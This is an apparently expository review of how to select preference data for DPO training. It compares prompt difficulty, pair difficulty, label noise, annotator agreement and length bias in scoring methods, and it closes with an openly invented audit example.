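| None (policy before DPO) | 18.10 | 17.63 | 23.75 |
| Hardest quarter | 24.23 | 25.96 | 34.31 |
| Easier prompts, lowest and highest run | 28.15 to 30.83 | 28.32 to 28.81 | 34.45 to 35.25 |
| Easier prompts, average | 29.53 | 28.62 | 34.76 |

When trained on the hardest quarter of prompts, Tulu scored almost four points lower than in its weakest run on easier prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's run on the hardest quarter differed from the average by less than half a point. Each policy had only one run on the hardest quarter, so the smaller gaps are uncertain.

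When Xiao and colleagues trained a separate policy on each quarter, the results improved steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest. The pass-or-fail model predicts that very easy prompts teach as little as very hard ones, but these results showed no sign of that. One reason may be that the best of five good answers can still be noticeably better than the worst.

They also trained on only the easiest 30% of prompts. With Tulu, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.89, compared with 34.37 for the full dataset and 33.48 for a random 30%. The Arena-Hard scores were 40.1, 38.8 and 34.1 respectively. They tried several percentages and 30% scored best on AlpacaEval 2, so some of the gain there may come from tuning to the benchmark. The smaller gain over the full dataset on Arena-Hard is probably a better estimate of the improvement.

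Several attempts to make the hard prompts more useful failed. Training on the prompts in order from easy to hard gave a score of 33.78 on AlpacaEval 2. Choosing the best of 20 answers to the hard prompts, instead of the best of five, gave 33.64 or 33.17, depending on the setting. Taking the chosen answers from the larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 34.41 in one setting and 26.08 in another.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the cause is hard prompts exceeding the policy's capacity, not poor chosen answers. Their experiments don't fully rule out poor chosen answers, though. If the policy can't do a task, 15 more attempts may not produce a good answer, and a larger model's answers may be hard to learn from because the policy would rarely write anything like them.

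### What a low average reward measures

A prompt can have a low average reward because the policy answers it badly. But the reward model's scores aren't comparable from one prompt to another, so the average can also be low because the reward model gives low scores to all answers to that kind of prompt. If it gave all poems low scores, prompts asking for poems would fill the hardest quarter even if the policy wrote them well.

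We can't separate these explanations using the correlation of 0.68 between the rankings for two policies. The same reward model scored both policies, so a general tendency to give poems low scores would make the two rankings more alike.

A second reward model, ArmoRM, provides better evidence because it was trained on different data with a different loss. Its ranking of the prompts correlated at 0.72 with the first model's, and the hardest quarters of the two rankings, each roughly 15,000 prompts, had more than 9,400 in common. The ranking therefore isn't just a quirk of one reward model, but both models could have the same biases.

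The strongest evidence that low reward indicates difficulty is that GPT-4o's difficulty ratings matched the quarters Xiao and colleagues used more than 85% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random labels.

The 85% figure is surprisingly high, however. GPT-4o rated only the questions, yet it apparently matched the quarters better than the second reward model, which scores the answers and agreed on only about 60% of the hardest quarter. Comparing the policy's answers with a reference model's would provide a separate check.

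The average reward can be useful without measuring difficulty. Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with ArmoRM and a third reward model, and both times training on the easiest 30% of prompts beat training on the full dataset by 2.5 to 3 points on AlpacaEval 2. But if the low scores partly reflect a bias against certain kinds of prompts, the filter may remove most prompts of one kind, and an average over 805 varied test prompts might not show the harm.

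### Hard pairs from easy prompts

The experiments above rank prompts, where a prompt is hard if the policy answers it badly. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks preference pairs, including their labels. A pair is hard if the policy has trouble learning which answer was marked as better.

They measured the difficulty of a pair as follows:

1. Split the dataset in half at random and train a copy of the policy with DPO on each half.
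2. Compute each copy's DPO loss on the pairs it has not seen.
3. Repeat this with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.

A high loss means that the copies tended to rank the two answers against the label. Gao and colleagues compared the measure with the point in training after which a model consistently ranked a pair correctly. The rank correlation was between 0.92 and 0.94 for four models.

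Two examples from a dataset of about 7,000 pairs show how pair difficulty can differ from prompt difficulty. In one of the easiest pairs, the prompt asks for spaces between words that have run together. The chosen answer adds them, while the rejected one imitates a small child giggling and bouncing. In one of the hardest pairs, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short travel notice. The rejected answer punctuates it, while the chosen one adds a long, unrequested description of the route. Both tasks are trivial, so a complexity score would rate both prompts low, but the second pair is hard because its label is probably wrong.

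A difficult prompt can also produce an easy pair. With 64 answers to a six-constraint prompt, a program can often find one that meets five constraints and another that meets two. Kim and colleagues varied the difficulty of the prompt and of the pair separately. On four-constraint prompts where the chosen answer met all four, replacing a rejected answer that met one constraint with one that met three lowered the IFEval score after training from 79.24 to 74.09. Moving from four to six constraints, with the chosen answer still meeting three more than the rejected one, lowered the score by less than two points, so the choice of answers mattered more than the difficulty of the prompt.

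Gao and colleagues found that removing the hardest pairs helped. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B had a length-controlled win rate of 15.1 after DPO on all of UltraFeedback and 27.1 after DPO on the easiest half. Llama-3-8B had win rates of 18.2 and 24.9. Arena-Hard scores were also higher with the easiest half, at 17.0 versus 10.4 for Mistral-7B and 24.1 versus 15.9 for Llama-3-8B. The size of these gains is less certain because the full-dataset scores came from another research group's paper. But in Gao and colleagues' own runs, which all used one training recipe, training on easier pairs still gave better results for four models on two datasets.

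Removing hard pairs also lowered mathematics scores. Mistral-7B solved 40.7% of the problems in GSM8K before DPO, 30.4% after training on all the pairs, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60%, and only 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao and colleagues say this happened because they had removed many mathematics examples, and because the policy often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. The other three models also scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower on GSM8K with the easiest half than with all the pairs.

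It is unclear how many of the hardest pairs have wrong labels. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% and saw no improvement, which they take as evidence that labelling errors are not the main cause. But if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would leave 70% wrong, so the test shows only that most of the labels were probably right. They also tried reversing only the labels that ArmoRM flagged as wrong, which raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by less than a point. This is stronger evidence for their view if ArmoRM can detect the errors. When they examined individual cases, though, they described the hardest examples as likely to be mislabelled, conceptually complex, or unlike the rest of the data.

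### Keeping the pairs that others remove

Qi, Xu and Jin, in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite and train only on the hardest 10% of pairs. Both groups rank pairs, so the disagreement can't come from one ranking prompts and the other ranking pairs. They also rank by nearly the same quantity. Qi, Xu and Jin use the implicit reward gap $g$, which is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and Gao and colleagues use the loss itself, $-\log \sigma(g)$.

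The loss falls as the gap rises. Gaps of 2, 0 and −2 give losses of 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. If the same model computed the gap and the loss, the pairs with the smallest gaps would be those with the highest losses.

Qi, Xu and Jin rank pairs by the signed value of their gaps, so they first select the pairs with the most negative gaps, where the scoring model prefers the rejected answer. If the scoring model disagreed with at least 10% of the labels, every selected pair would be one where it disagreed with the label. In their theoretical argument, they assume that gaps are not negative and claim that pairs with gaps near zero get the most weight in training. But the gaps come from a separate model, and every pair starts with the same weight for the policy they train.

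The case for hard pairs therefore rests on the experiments. Qi, Xu and Jin trained Tulu on 10% of four datasets and compared several ways of selecting that 10%. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | Method attributed to Gao and colleagues, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 17.92 | 16.58 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
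| Skywork | Automated | 20.56 | 19.60 | 17.46 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | Automated | 18.41 | 17.53 | 16.69 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | Automated | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.09 | 18.74 |

The hardest pairs beat a random 10% on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. This consistency is encouraging, but each margin is small. When Xiao and colleagues tested three random samples, the Tulu scores differed by up to 2.7 points, although their judging set-up was evidently different.

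The results are easier to reconcile given how much data each group kept. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping about half of UltraFeedback, and they found that very small selections did worse because they contained only the simplest examples. At 10%, their rule would keep mostly pairs like the one with the giggling answer. The table therefore doesn't test the setting they recommend. It may not test their method either, because Qi, Xu and Jin describe that method as favouring large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, while Gao and colleagues use the loss on unseen pairs.

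The scoring models differed too. Gao and colleagues used copies of the policy trained on half of the dataset, so a high loss could mean that a pair was too hard for that policy. Qi, Xu and Jin used a public Llama 3 model already trained with several rounds of DPO. A pair that is too hard for a weaker policy might just be nearly tied when the Llama 3 model scores it.

Even Qi, Xu and Jin got poor results from training on only the very hardest pairs. They trained reward models on different shares of SHP and measured how often each model scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a collection of pairs with known preferences. Accuracy was 62.8% with the hardest 5%, 70.6% with the hardest 10%, 71.1% with the hardest 15% and 70.1% with all the data. The hardest 5% still contained about 19,000 pairs, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the whole drop, and wrong labels are a plausible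 cause.

The distinction between prompts and pairs helps reconcile the findings of Qi, Xu and Jin with those of Xiao and colleagues. A developer can choose prompts that the policy answers well and, among those, keep pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart. RIP selects roughly this combination. It is less clear how the benefit of hard pairs fits with the finding by Kim and colleagues that training works better with larger margins. However, they measured the actual difference in quality between answers, while an implicit reward gap measures how well a model distinguishes them. If a prompt asks for a sentence of exactly 23 words, a model might assign similar implicit rewards to a sentence of 23 words and one of 22, although only the first meets the request.

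### Stronger policies and harder data

A stronger policy can probably use more of the difficult data. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs from easy to hard and trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of them. The best share was about 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. They estimated each value by fitting a curve to ten runs.

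The effect of training on harder prompts depends on more than model size. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Tulu did much worse when trained on the hardest quarter of prompts than on easier ones, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did almost as well. Both models have 8 billion parameters and belong to the Llama 3.1 family, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had received more training before the experiment and already scored higher.

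A difficulty ranking is therefore most useful for the policy that produced it. Gao and colleagues got somewhat worse results when they used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model than when they used the larger model's own ranking. A difficulty cut-off chosen for one policy may also discard too much data for its stronger successor.

The policies in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and much stronger models have appeared since. Those models may fail few prompts, even in the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback. A stronger policy can learn from hard pairs whose labels are subtle but correct, but using one doesn't correct wrong labels.

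### Whether people agree on hard prompts

Developers who pay people for labels may also get more labelling mistakes on hard prompts. A person comparing two answers to a prompt with six constraints has twelve things to check, whereas a program can count seven parentheses instantly.

People agree less often on hard pairs. The clearest evidence is a 2020 experiment, described in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), in which people compared summaries. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same policy, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Chance agreement was 50%.

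These figures give a rough estimate of label accuracy if we assume that one summary is always better and that each labeller independently picks it with probability $q$. Two labellers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 65% agreement implies that $q$ is about 0.77, and 80% agreement implies about 0.89. About 23% of the labels would then be wrong for the hard comparisons and 11% for the easy ones. This is a concern for preference training, where both answers often come from the same policy. Many of the disagreements could be resolved, since agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

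Agreement is also modest on open-ended requests. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for the MultiPref dataset and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. This measure of agreement counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public compared 209 pairs of answers on subjects including mathematics and logic. The two groups gave the same label to 70% of the pairs and opposite labels to only 4.5%. For the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other preferred one of the answers.

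These figures mix easy and hard prompts, so they can't show whether agreement falls as prompts get harder. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that disagreement can come from an ambiguous request or several acceptable answers, such as two good names for a bakery, as well as from mistakes. Low agreement may therefore identify easy, open-ended prompts as readily as difficult ones.

Individual people can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared each person's scores on pairs of similar prompts. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Differences between the answers may explain some of this, and the figures again don't separate easy prompts from hard ones.

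At least some of the data for a direct test already exist. HelpSteer2 has judgements from three to five people for each pair, so researchers could score its prompts for complexity and compare how much people agree at each level. They would need to account for differences between the answers, because a demanding prompt is still easy to label when one answer is excellent and the other is useless. A better test would have several people compare two answers from the policy in training, since those are the comparisons a developer would be paying for.

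## How scores favour long and unusual prompts

A prompt can score high because it is long or strange, even if it isn't demanding. Suppose one user pastes in a 600-word error log without asking anything, and another asks for a sentence about rain with exactly 23 words. The log may well get the higher score, because it gives a judge model more material to rate and its file names and numbers are hard to predict. A label for it would probably be wasted, because nobody knows what the user wanted.

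Every kind of score has a weakness of this sort, though researchers have measured only some of them.

| Score | What can raise it without making the prompt more useful | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, DEITA's scorer | Extra words, extra turns | Inferred from its training data and scoring rule |
| Complexity, tag count | More text to tag | Inferred |
| Complexity, direct rating | Long descriptions, equations | Overrating measured; length only suspected as the cause |
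| Perplexity of the prompt | Typos, rare languages, random strings, very short text | Inferred |
| Perplexity of an answer | Very short answers | Observed in instruction-tuning data |
| IFD | Open-ended writing tasks, answers that ignore the prompt | Effect of topic measured; effect of mismatch follows from the formula |
| Predicted failure | Refusals, text with no request | Partly measured, through low rewards |

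### Length in complexity scores

DEITA's scorer was trained on prompts that had each been rewritten five times. Each rewrite could add 10 to 20 words, so the final version could be 50 to 100 words longer than the original, and it usually ranked as the hardest. Length and difficulty therefore rose together within each group of rewrites, and a model could have predicted much of the ranking by counting words. It is unknown whether the scorer does this on real prompts.

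Tag counts probably have a similar bias. If a user describes their bakery, its customers and its history before asking for a name, the tagger finds several more topics, although the task is barely more difficult.

Direct ratings can also be too high. In *QuantumBench* (2025), human experts and a version of GPT-5 rated the difficulty of questions about quantum science on a five-level scale. The experts put most questions at level 2 or 3, while the model spread its ratings roughly evenly over levels 2 to 4. The paper suggests that long problem descriptions and many equations may have misled the model, but it doesn't test this. It also suggests that the model may have been unable to tell the middle levels apart.

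Some measures include length on purpose. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) reports that difficulty has no universally accepted definition and that complexity scores have used factors such as prompt length and perplexity. But a prompt can become harder without becoming longer. *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) illustrates this with problems of similar length that need more and more reasoning. It proposes measuring difficulty by the depth of reasoning a problem needs, partly because a judge model's ratings can depend on writing style and shift when the judge changes.

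### Short text and strange text

Perplexity has almost the opposite bias. It favours short prompts, because it averages over tokens and the first few tokens of a text are the hardest to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that the first three tokens of any prompt have an average loss of 8 and the rest have an average loss of 3. A five-token prompt then has an average loss of 6.0 and a perplexity of about 400, while a 100-token prompt has an average loss of 3.15 and a perplexity of about 23. A list of the prompts with the highest perplexity would therefore contain many fragments.

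Scores based on answers can also depend on length. When Liu and colleagues investigated why selecting instruction-tuning examples by answer perplexity worked so badly, they found that the high-perplexity examples typically had very short answers.

Prompts in a language that was rare in the scoring model's training data will also tend to have high perplexity, though there is little published evidence on the effect of language. Yu and colleagues, whose experiments provide much of the evidence on preference data, excluded all non-English prompts before they began. Pasted code could have high or low perplexity. Ordinary code is fairly predictable because it repeats keywords and variable names, while a list of passwords is close to random.

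They also removed about 70,000 WildChat prompts that started with the same instructions for describing images to Midjourney, an image generator. Near-copies tend to get similar scores, so if this template had scored highly, its copies could have filled a whole selection.

The effect of topic is clearer for IFD. Li and colleagues found that in Alpaca, requests to write, generate or create a story made up about 10% of the roughly 2,600 prompts with the highest scores, while requests to rewrite, edit or change a sentence made up about 11% of the same number with the lowest. Selecting prompts by IFD therefore also affects the mix of tasks, even if the developer doesn't intend it to.

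### Longest prompts and longest answers

If a score mostly measures length, selecting the longest examples should work about as well, and it takes almost no computation. Researchers have tried this mainly in instruction tuning, nearly always by selecting the longest answers, but Liu and colleagues tested prompts and answers separately. The table shows the MT-Bench grade of a model trained on 6,000 examples chosen by each rule, from a pool of relatively good data and from a weaker one.

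| Selection | Good pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest prompts | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest answer perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Most tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| DEITA's scorer | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Choosing the longest prompts was hardly better than choosing at random in the good pool and almost a point worse in the weaker pool. DEITA's scorer did better than prompt length in both, so it must measure something besides length, even if length influences it. Choosing by answer length worked much better than choosing by prompt length, and in the weaker pool it did slightly better than DEITA's scorer.

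In the best-known test of answer length, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*Long Is More for Alignment*, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. They compared it with the same model trained on LIMA, 1,000 examples that people had carefully chosen or written. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on the longest answers won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. It also beat a model trained on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rated highest for quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo had given most of the longest examples only 3.5 out of 5.

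GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers, so Zhao and colleagues ran several checks. When they made the answers similar in length by preventing the competing models from stopping before 150 tokens, the judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. People told to ignore length chose it over a model trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 comparisons.

Training on the longest examples did not always give the best results. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-2-13B had a win rate of 4.80% after training on the longest examples, 4.87% after training on those rated highest and 5.64% after training on LIMA. The rating method also did better than length on a dataset of more elaborate prompts, with 4.32% against 4.09%. Zhao and colleagues warn that length alone isn't enough, since LIMA's answers are on average about twice as long as the ones they selected.

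Results from other groups are mixed. *Instruction Mining* (2023) found that longer answers went with lower data quality, measured by a model's loss after training, possibly because the training software cut off very long examples. *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (2024) presents a method that outperformed selecting the longest answers, even though the answers it chose were shorter. Its selections had a Jaccard similarity of about 50% with the longest examples, so two sets of equal size would share about two thirds of their members. In the 2025 experiments with T-SHIRT, selecting the longest answers did about as well as IFD on average.

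### Length on preference data

In preference data, the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers have different effects. Yu and colleagues trained some policies on the pairs with the longest chosen answers and others on the pairs with the longest rejected answers. The table gives the reward that ArmoRM assigned to each policy's validation answers. The WildChat and HelpSteer2 columns use different validation prompts, so rewards can only be compared within a column.

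| Pairs kept | WildChat | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1831 | 0.1458 |
| Half with the longest chosen answers | 0.1828 | 0.1446 |
| Quarter with the longest chosen answers | 0.1811 | 0.1449 |
| Half with the longest rejected answers | 0.1857 | 0.1513 |
| Quarter with the longest rejected answers | 0.1847 | 0.1478 |

Keeping the pairs with the longest chosen answers is closest to the rule that worked in instruction tuning, but on preference data it did not improve on using all the pairs. On WildChat, the half with the longest chosen answers did slightly better than a random half, which had a reward of 0.1820. Keeping the pairs with the longest rejected answers helped on both datasets. One likely reason is that a very short rejected answer is often a refusal or a reply to a nonsensical prompt, so this filter removes bad prompts. But ArmoRM may also score longer answers higher, which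 would exaggerate the benefit.

These comparisons don't include the length of the prompt, the only one of the three lengths that a developer knows before sampling.

### What an unfiltered pool contains

The damage from a bias towards unusual prompts depends on how many bad prompts the pool contains. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct grade WildChat prompts from 1 (useful) to 5 (harmful for training), without showing them answers. Both models gave a 4 or 5 to 22.9% of the prompts. In an earlier version of the paper, with GPT-4 Turbo as the only judge, 31.59% of 20,000 prompts counted as low quality. The share depends a good deal on the judge and the cut-off. It may also depend on length, because Yu and colleagues told the judges that a useful prompt should be concise.

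To find unsafe prompts, Yu and colleagues had both models answer each prompt three times and counted the prompt as unsafe if any answer was a refusal on safety grounds. 12.27% of prompts met this test. A single refusal was enough, so the figure probably includes some harmless requests.

They then measured how much of this each part of RIP removed. The first two columns of results are theirs. The last two are estimates for the prompts that each filter discards. These estimates assume that each single filter keeps half of the pool and that the shares hold for all 20,000 prompts.

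| Filter | Low quality, kept (%) | Unsafe, kept (%) | Low quality, discarded (%) | Unsafe, discarded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 12.27 | – | – |
| High reward for the rejected answer | 10.4 | 0.04 | 35 | 25 |
| Long rejected answer | 13.9 | 0.02 | 32 | 25 |
| Small reward gap | 17.7 | 8.07 | 28 | 16 |
| RIP (all three) | 8.9 | 0.00 | 27 | 16 |

This audit measures how many bad prompts are in an unfiltered pool and among those RIP removes, but not how many a difficulty score would select, since Yu and colleagues didn't report the same shares for tag counts, perplexity or IFD. The closest evidence is the estimate that about 35% of discarded prompts with a low reward for the rejected answer are low quality, compared with 23% of a random sample. A developer looking for prompts on which the policy gives terrible answers would want many of these discarded prompts. But this reward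 is for the worst of 64 answers, so it could be low even if the policy rarely fails on the prompt.

On these figures, RIP also discards about 11,300 prompts that are not low quality, or 73% of the 15,462 it discards in total.

Discarding prompts was useful in some cases and doubtful in others. One group of 804 discarded prompts consisted of film-script dialogue with no instruction, and another of 279 was mostly story excerpts. Losing these probably does little harm. But a third group of 646 clearly asked for a very short reply to a message in a discussion. Yu and colleagues say that the rejected answers to these prompts scored above average, so the length test seems to have removed many of the prompts because the policy had done what the user asked. A fourth group of 466, mostly requests for comic stories about fictional characters, had poor answers because the policy tended to refuse. A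 failure predictor could give these prompts a high score, and labels on them would mostly compare one refusal with another.

### When length is a sign of difficulty

Long prompts are often harder. A user who pastes in a 20-page contract and asks which clauses contradict each other has set a difficult task, partly because of the contract's length. In the mathematics experiments with probes, question length alone partly predicted how often models would succeed. Similarly, a policy probably makes more mistakes in a rare language such as Burushaski than in English, so labels from people who speak that language could be especially valuable.

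Removing all correlation between complexity scores and prompt length can remove useful information. Suppose that each doubling of a prompt's length raises its complexity score by 0.4 points, of which 0.3 reflects harder tasks and 0.1 is the judge's bias. A regression of the score on length estimates only the total, 0.4, and subtracting it removes the part that reflects harder tasks along with the bias.

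A developer can estimate how much of the judge's preference for long prompts reflects real difficulty, and how much is bias, by measuring difficulty in another way. For example, they could sample eight answers to each of 500 prompts, grade them, and check whether the failure rate also rises with prompt length. If it doesn't, the preference is probably bias. This takes only 4,000 answers, but the grader also needs to be free of length bias, so prompts whose answers a program can check are best.

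### An audit with invented numbers

*MADS* (2026) checks for length bias in its method, which chooses instruction-tuning examples by which neurons a prompt activates. Longer prompts might activate more neurons just because they contain more text, so the paper uses a logistic regression on prompt length and activation complexity to predict which examples the method selects. The standardized effects were 0.551 for length and 1.041 for complexity. If these are effects per standard deviation, an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of selection by about 1.7 for length and 2.8 for complexity.

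The paper reasonably concludes that the method captures more than length, but a method that selects by activations will almost inevitably show an effect of activations. The effect of length is more informative because it remained among prompts with the same activation complexity. There seems to be no comparable test for the four kinds of score used on preference data, but developers can run one on their own pool of prompts.

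All the numbers in the following audit are invented. A developer has 20,000 prompts with complexity scores from 1 to 6 and plans to label the 5,000 with the highest scores.

The selected prompts have a median length of 220 tokens, compared with 50 for the rejected ones. The developer divides the pool into four equal bands by length.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Prompts in the pool | Selected by score | Selected within bands |
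|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 5,000 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 25 to 74 | 5,000 | 600 | 1,250 |
| 75 to 199 | 5,000 | 1,350 | 1,250 |
| 200 or more | 5,000 | 2,800 | 1,250 |

More than half of the selection comes from the longest quarter of the pool. The same table with languages or topics as rows would show, for instance, whether the score overselects code.

**Regress the score on log length.** The logarithm makes sense because going from 20 to 40 tokens usually changes a prompt more than going from 1,020 to 1,040. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the fitted line is

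$$\hat{s} = 0.4 + 0.4\log_2 n$$

with a correlation of 0.6, so length explains 36% of the variance in scores. An 8-token request for a proof has an expected score of 1.6, and a 512-token request to tidy up meeting notes has an expected score of 4.0. If their actual scores are 3.5 and 4.4, the notes rank higher. But the proof scores 1.9 points more than its length predicts and the notes only 0.4 points more, so subtracting the prediction reverses the order.

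Taking the 1,250 highest-scoring prompts from each length band, as in the last column of the table, replaces 1,650 of the 5,000 prompts. Short prompts then rank only against other short prompts. Some bias remains in the top band, where a 5,000-token prompt still ranks against one of 200 tokens.

The developer mixes the 100 highest-scoring prompts with 100 random ones and sorts them by hand without looking at the scores.

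| Type of prompt | Top 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and demanding | 55 | 20 |
| Clear but routine | 20 | 55 |
| Pasted text with no request | 14 | 9 |
| Damaged or cut off | 4 | 10 |
| In a language the labellers can't read | 7 | 6 |

The score clearly finds more demanding prompts. The difference between 14 and 9 is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence that the score favours pasted text. Very high scores may also have problems. The developer should read another 100 prompts from the whole selection before judging it.

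**Train on selections of equal size.** The developer trains a policy on each selection of 5,000 and compares win rates against a fixed baseline.

| Selection | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Random, three samples | 29.2 to 30.8 |
| Longest prompts | 31.2 |
| Highest scores | 31.5 |
| Highest scores within length bands | 32.6 |

The highest-scoring prompts beat the random average of 30.0 by 1.5 points, but the longest prompts, chosen without using the score, beat it by 1.2. Without that baseline, the developer would have credited the whole gain to the score. Selecting within length bands does best here, which suggests that the extra long prompts were not helping. If this method had reached only 30.2, the score would seem to have worked mainly through length, and removing the link between them would have been a mistake. The random samples differ by 1.6 points, so the developer should repeat the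 other runs before relying on a gap of 1.1.

### What the remedies cost

| Step | Cost | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates and text with no request before scoring | Almost nothing with simple rules; one reading of the pool with a judge model | Unusual but genuine requests |
| Subtract the score that length predicts | Seconds of computing | Difficulty that comes with length |
| Select within length bands | Seconds of computing | The option of giving more labels to long prompts |
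| Select within languages or topics | A classifier run over the whole pool | Reliable rankings in small groups |
| Read 300 prompts | About five hours at a minute each | Nothing, if the reader only reports problems |
| Train on every selection | Six training runs and about 15,300 labels | Most of the savings from selecting prompts |

The last step is by far the most expensive if people supply the labels. The selections overlap, but together they cover about 15,300 of the 20,000 prompts, three times the developer's budget. A reward model could label them for the comparison, and people could then label only the winning selection. But a reward model biased towards long answers might lead the developer to choose the wrong selection.

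The developer could also run a smaller test with people. Selecting within bands replaces 1,650 prompts with 1,650 others, and the two methods differ only on these. People could compare two answers to each of 200 dropped prompts and 200 added ones, and the developer could record how often they clearly prefer one answer. This takes 400 labels, all of which can go into the training data afterwards. The test shows whether people have clear preferences more often on the long prompts or on the short ones that replace them, but it doesn't show which selection trains the better policy.
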